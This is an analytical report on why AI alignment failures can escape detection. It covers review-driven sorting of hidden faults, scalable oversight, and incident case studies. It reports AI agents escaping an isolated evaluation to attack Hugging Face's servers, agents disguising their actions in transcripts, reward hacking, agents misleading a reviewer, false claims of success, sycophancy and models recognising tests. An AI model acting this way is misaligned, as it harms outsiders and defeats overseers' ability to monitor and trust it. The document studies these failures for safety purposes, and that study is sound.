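Even if few errors are invisible to evaluators when training starts, these can make up most of the errors left at the end. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute apply this to plans for AI agents to do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. They argue that much of this research has no clear standard of success and that people make systematic errors in judging it, such as when deciding whether tests on a weak model are evidence about a stronger one. If developers train agents on human approval, the remaining mistakes will mostly be those that reviewers are least likely to catch, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

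Suppose a system starts with 1,000 faults. In each cycle of review and repair, reviewers have a 50% chance of catching each of 990 faults and never catch the other 10.

| Cycles | Catchable faults left | Hidden faults left | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| 3 | 124 | 10 | 7% |
| 5 | 31 | 10 | 24% |
| 7 | 8 | 10 | 56% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 91% |

The hidden share of faults rises from 1 to about 91 per cent, but the system is now much safer, with about 11 faults instead of 1,000. The rise is only a sorting effect, which adds no hidden faults and does no harm unless someone takes the lack of new reports as evidence that few faults remain.

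Training can also create hidden faults. Suppose that 5 per cent of the faults reviewers catch are disguised instead of repaired, because reviewers approve the disguised version just as readily. Over ten cycles, reviewers catch about 989 faults, so about 49 become hidden, and the total number of hidden faults rises from 10 to 59. More review would therefore create more hidden faults. In the CUDA example, an agent that always used normal logging would never hide a failure, but training on the evaluator's choices would lead it to hide every one.

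Bowkis and colleagues describe both effects as optimisation pressure, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. Sorting requires unequal detection probabilities, which almost certainly exist. Creating hidden faults also requires that training can reach a disguise at least as easily as a repair, which depends on the task. The sorting argument assumes that repairing visible faults leaves hidden ones unchanged, but if a visible and a hidden fault have the same cause, one repair may fix both.

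Science progresses even though human researchers make mistakes that reviewers miss, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that later work usually exposes these errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an invisible medium that carried light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Such errors had a low but nonzero probability of detection. But an error in judging whether an AI system is safe may surface only after developers have released a dangerous one. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI agents to make mistakes that look unfamiliar to human reviewers, and to produce more work than reviewers can read carefully.

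### Better-informed evaluators

The most direct remedy is to show evaluators more information. In the CUDA example, an evaluator who could read the commands as well as the log would see that the agent had suppressed errors. If providing full information for every case takes too many resources, developers can combine a few thorough evaluations with many less thorough ones, much as the software company inspected a small share of its updates. This assumes that the extra information distinguishes bad cases from good ones and that the evaluator understands it, which in the CUDA example means knowing what the commands do.

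Evaluators could also ask the AI system what it did. Lang and colleagues point out that this would bring evaluators closer to full observation, but it requires a way to extract what the system has represented about the situation and translate it into terms people understand. If training rewards answers that sound good, the answers have the same problem as the original behaviour.

Bowkis and colleagues list several ways to improve the judges, including selecting and training them, making the agent point out its important decisions, and organising structured discussions among experts. They expect all of these to help but not to be enough, because some questions are too hard for any human judge.

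### Splitting a judgement into parts

Scalable oversight is a family of methods for evaluating work that is too difficult for a person to judge directly. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about an answer, and a human judge has to decide only the point on which they still disagree. Other methods break a large task into smaller ones that people can check, then combine the results.

These methods assume that people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but some parts may be nearly as hard to judge. For example, if an argument for a system's safety depends on an experiment with a small model, someone still has to decide how much that experiment reveals about the large one. Bowkis and colleagues consider splitting useful as long as the parts are easier than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

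Combining the parts is also difficult, because their errors may be related. Suppose ten studies each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a system is safe. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and all reach the wrong conclusion if it is, the chance is at least 5 per cent. A judge could check each study perfectly on its own without noticing that their errors are related. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing scalable oversight methods have no satisfactory way to handle such shared errors.

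### Learning from tasks that people can check

Developers could instead train the system only on cases that evaluators can judge and rely on it to generalise to the rest. This removes the direct incentive to hide errors, because training never rewards a hidden error.

Reviewers' feedback doesn't fully determine what the system learns. If reviewers notice all the damage in the training cases, "avoid damage" and "avoid damage that reviewers would notice" produce the same behaviour there, so the result depends on which rule the training process tends to produce. That could well be "avoid damage", for instance because it is simpler, but this is an assumption about the training process that the feedback can't confirm.

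Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar problem for research skills. Developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it becomes good at designing new experiments that reveal dishonesty. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may learn to predict them perfectly without learning much about honesty. Bowkis and colleagues are less worried about the difference between training and deployment, because developers can reduce it through online learning. Online learning helps the system keep up with new kinds of cases, but it doesn't make anyone better at judging them.

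One way to test generalisation is to use tasks that experts can judge and other people can't. Non-experts supervise the training, and experts then check the results. Bowkis and colleagues recommend such experiments because the right answer is known. Applying the findings to questions that no expert can judge requires assuming that systems generalise to those questions in the same way.

This assumption matters more for some kinds of research than for others. Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that a lot of alignment research resembles ordinary empirical science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating, and he is more hopeful about that part. When researchers at Anthropic tested automated alignment research in August 2026, they chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and complying with prompts designed to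 bypass a model's safeguards. They contrasted these with problems that are hard to supervise, including scalable oversight.

A task can also be easy to judge in principle but too dangerous to try. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to obtain. The most direct way to find out whether a system would misuse control of a power grid is to give it control and watch. A simulation is safer, but its results are useful only if the system would behave the same way with the real grid.

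## What is known about failures of AI systems

A failure of an AI system can be discovered in ordinary use, only through a costly inspection, too late to repair, or never. A collection of known failures can't include the last kind. If most known failures were discovered quickly, that might be because failures usually are, or because the collection is missing those that are discovered late or never.

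How a failure was discovered is still informative. If users complained about it within days, ordinary use can reveal failures of that kind. If it was discovered only because investigators spent weeks on it, failures can go unnoticed in ordinary use, and there are probably others that nobody has looked for.

Arguments from a good record have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives experience with earlier models as its first reason to think that the company's models have no severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. This experience is stronger evidence the more likely such misalignment was to surface. Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that an earlier model was badly misaligned, and no such misalignment has surfaced. The suspicion should fall to about 1 per cent if misalignment had a 90 per cent chance of surfacing, but only to about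 9 per cent if it had a 10 per cent chance.

### A failure that users noticed

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. AI researchers call this tendency to please users "sycophancy". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's tests.

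The new version did well on standard test questions, and people in a trial with a small number of users seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research projects on related problems. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

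Training on user approval probably also helped cause the problem. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The trial relied partly on the same kind of rating, so it was poorly suited to catching the sycophancy.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of the problem before the reversal.

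The release could have revealed what the trial had missed even if the chance of detecting each error stayed the same. Suppose one flattering answer in 100,000 leads to a complaint that reaches the engineers. A trial with 10,000 such answers has a 90 per cent chance of producing no complaint, whereas ten million such answers a day produce about 100 complaints daily.

The episode is good evidence that a common and conspicuous failure surfaces quickly in a product with many users. It is much weaker evidence that mild sycophancy would surface, because users could compare the update with the version they had used a week earlier. They would have had no such comparison if the model had always flattered them a little.

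### An intrusion that its victim noticed

The most serious known case of 2026 was also discovered during ordinary operation, but at a company other than the one that built the AI. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI.

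The agents belonged to OpenAI. They were taking a test of hacking ability and had escaped from its isolated environment. The software developer Simon Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of the announcement but realised only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. The table combines the dates from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

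| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the later security response did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to the message board | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
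| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity caused an outage in an internal service | Staff rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board, and resumed the evaluations |
| 13–16 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | It disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation and connected it to the attack the next day |

For the M/p bound, a mistake counts as revealed only if the learner changes in response, so the May and June sightings count as misses even though somebody saw the failure both times. If staff notice half of all failures but the company acts on only one in ten reports, the effective detection probability is 0.05 instead of 0.5. A learner with a mistake bound of 20 then makes up to 400 mistakes on average instead of 40.

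The repair in early July dealt with the outage and some of the security holes, but not with the agents' tendency to look for ways around their restrictions. The agents had a new message board by 8 July.

Several signals appeared over nearly eight weeks, which is moderately good evidence that large and repeated failures tend to surface. But the decisive signal came after the agents had, according to Axios, run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The companies could still recover by revoking credentials and rebuilding systems, so the incident is only weak evidence for irreparable failures. It does show that an AI system can seriously harm outsiders before its developer knows about it.

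### What only an investigation revealed

Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had attacked it, but not why. To find out, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files.

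About 1,200 agents communicated on the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many agents had impossible tasks. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had got them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

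In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised some of its actions, always on a small scale, which made the record false. The disguises were aimed at the scoring program, but they can also mislead people who use the transcripts to find out what agents did. The 7 per cent is a lower limit, because it can't include disguises that also fooled the investigators.

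The investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, although the credits also paid for experiments. The evaluation had launched tens of thousands of agents, and studying 20,000 transcripts at that price would cost about $6 million. The investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity.

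In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, commenters objected that the investigators could answer only seven agreed questions about a limited period and had no access to the model behind most of the activity. One commenter quoted a footnote saying that an AI analyst had described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that this was malicious. The investigators had relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a minor part in the attack. They saw no sign that an analyst had lied, but the example shows how an inspector can share a blind spot with the system it inspects.

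This is the strongest evidence available on failures that only a laborious inspection reveals. The transcripts existed all along, but no one was reading them. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI tuned its monitors to this kind of behaviour for its review of the incident.

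The same review found that during one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment, and some received high rewards for it. One agent was supposed to recreate a program, but found a way to copy the original and scored well. The reward didn't distinguish copying from honest work, so the training process couldn't detect the error, although people who read the agents' reasoning afterwards could. A failure that is undetectable with one kind of feedback can therefore be detectable with another that takes more work.

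Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that some of these cases came out because companies started looking.

### Failures that have a benchmark

Once people can measure a failure, they can often reduce it with few resources. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known failures to reduce, including sycophancy, deception, privacy violations and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests with a numerical score.

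Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, received the scores and tried again. The agents could read each other's results but never saw the test questions. An automatic check disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge or its ability to do math or follow instructions.

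Chen and colleagues scored a method on each benchmark by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. They combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of one third but a geometric mean of zero.

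For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never worked on. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, and a team that patches one narrow symptom could easily run into the same problem.

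Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

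Most of these improvements were partial. In the sycophancy tests that compared set-ups, the full set-up closed 23 to 29 per cent of the gap. In a trial closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65 per cent on an automated alignment test, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

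The experiment is strong evidence that the repair loop can get from a known failure to a working correction. It offers almost no evidence about whether the loop can find unknown failures, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that people already knew how to detect. They point out that agents have nothing to improve on if a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that some failures may appear only in work that takes days. One of their suggestions is to train a model to predict the failures of the next generation of AI systems from those of earlier generations, but such a model could learn only from failures that somebody had found.

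A monitor flagged suspicious runs by the agents, and a second review confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4 per cent). Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. None of the confirmed cases affected the reported results. The share of cheating that the monitor catches is unknown, so 2.4 per cent is a lower limit on the cheating rate.

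### Wrong answers that people approve

In the 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a model on human approval. They gave people a few minutes to judge answers the model produced before and after this training. The training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 per cent for questions about long texts and by 18 per cent for programming problems.

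The models in that experiment are long out of date, but the result shows that training can make errors harder to see for the evaluators it relies on. This is strong evidence that errors can be hidden from hurried evaluators, but it doesn't show that any errors are impossible to detect, because the researchers had the correct answers and could count the mistakes.

More recent models also present bad work as good. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures for coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. These failures are easy to count because any claim of success on an impossible task is false, whereas someone has to check the work when a task is hard but possible. Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so for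 now the figures are stronger evidence that the work needs inspection than that errors stay hidden.

Judging research is harder, because the right answer may be unknown. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The standard was the preferences of experienced researchers, who often disagreed. Estimated agreement between them was 53 per cent before they discussed the proposals. After discussion it was 68 per cent, counting only judgements they were strongly confident about. Keeping only pairs with a clear difference in scores raised it to 77 per cent and left 92 pairs.

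The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60 per cent of the time. This is barely distinguishable from guessing, because with only 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that the model apparently couldn't search the web. The researchers and the model might both do better with more time and resources.

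When two researchers prefer different proposals, at least one of them is wrong. The low agreement is therefore moderate evidence that evaluators of safety research make many errors, but it can't reveal errors they all share.

AI judges may share at least one such error. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. It found a persistent optimism bias in current models, which rated methods as sounder than the reviewers did. Ten models with this bias could therefore all approve the same unsound proposal. Because the labels are opinions, this is moderate evidence that AI judges share a bias and no evidence about errors the reviewers missed.

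### Tests that models recognise

Test results are poor evidence of safety if a model recognises the tests and behaves well only during them. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its risk assessment and acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also acknowledges that some kinds of misalignment that appear only in particular situations may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

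Accidental clues can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI research agent that writes a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) and puts "scheming" in the file name. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and a reviewer might not think to check for it. In the trial with Claude Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any training data that made the model more aware of being tested, because such data could have raised its score without improving its behaviour in real use.

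Differences between tests and real use can also make a model look worse than it is. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often its model tried to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A failure rate measured in one setting may therefore overstate or understate the rate in another.

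Outside reviewers have also questioned how much Anthropic's methods can detect. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with "low" as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

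Jurkovic and colleagues based this fairly brief review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. The review is good evidence that nobody knows what share of flaws the methods catch. It gives little reason to think that the models have a severe hidden flaw, because when that share is unknown, the results of an inspection are compatible with many hidden flaws or none.

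In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Some blind spots come from gaps in safeguards rather than from the model's abilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. However well the filters worked elsewhere, they could not have stopped a dangerous answer in those chats. This is clear evidence that detection can be very uneven across uses of the same system. It doesn't show that any dangerous answers got through, and the gap was eventually discovered.

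### Two readings of the same record

People who expect repeated correction to work can point out that the known incidents led to better detection. After the sycophancy update, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and allowed doubts about a model's behaviour to block a release, even when its metrics look good. After the Hugging Face incident, it began to require that written reasoning be monitored whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June, when staff let the evaluation continue.

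On this view, raising the detection probability matters more than preventing every failure in advance. After the sycophancy update, OpenAI wrote that its tests would not catch everything and that real-world use helps reveal subtle problems. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that repairs may also soon be cheap, since their agents cost about $4 an hour. Even the Hugging Face incident fits this view fairly well. It was serious enough to change how OpenAI works, but the companies could recover, and the agents left a long record that people could mostly read.

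People who doubt that correction will be enough consider those same features lucky. The agents in July caused an outage, wrote tens of thousands of messages and attacked a company that was watching its servers. More capable agents might do none of this. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

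Bowkis and colleagues argue that science corrects its errors well when hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well when they are hard to test, as in psychology. They don't expect AI alignment to correct itself well, since an error may surface only after a dangerous release. The METR review supports part of this argument. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do much harm, the risk may rise as the models improve, even if failures become no more common.

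The two sides disagree more about whether later failures will be as easy to notice and recover from than about these incidents themselves. The known cases are a poor guide to this, because failures that are easy to notice are the most likely to become known. Better records would help. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically. If the logs recorded who first noticed each failure and how long it had gone on, they would show whether routine monitoring was finding a growing share of the known failures before outsiders did, though they would still omit failures that nobody noticed.
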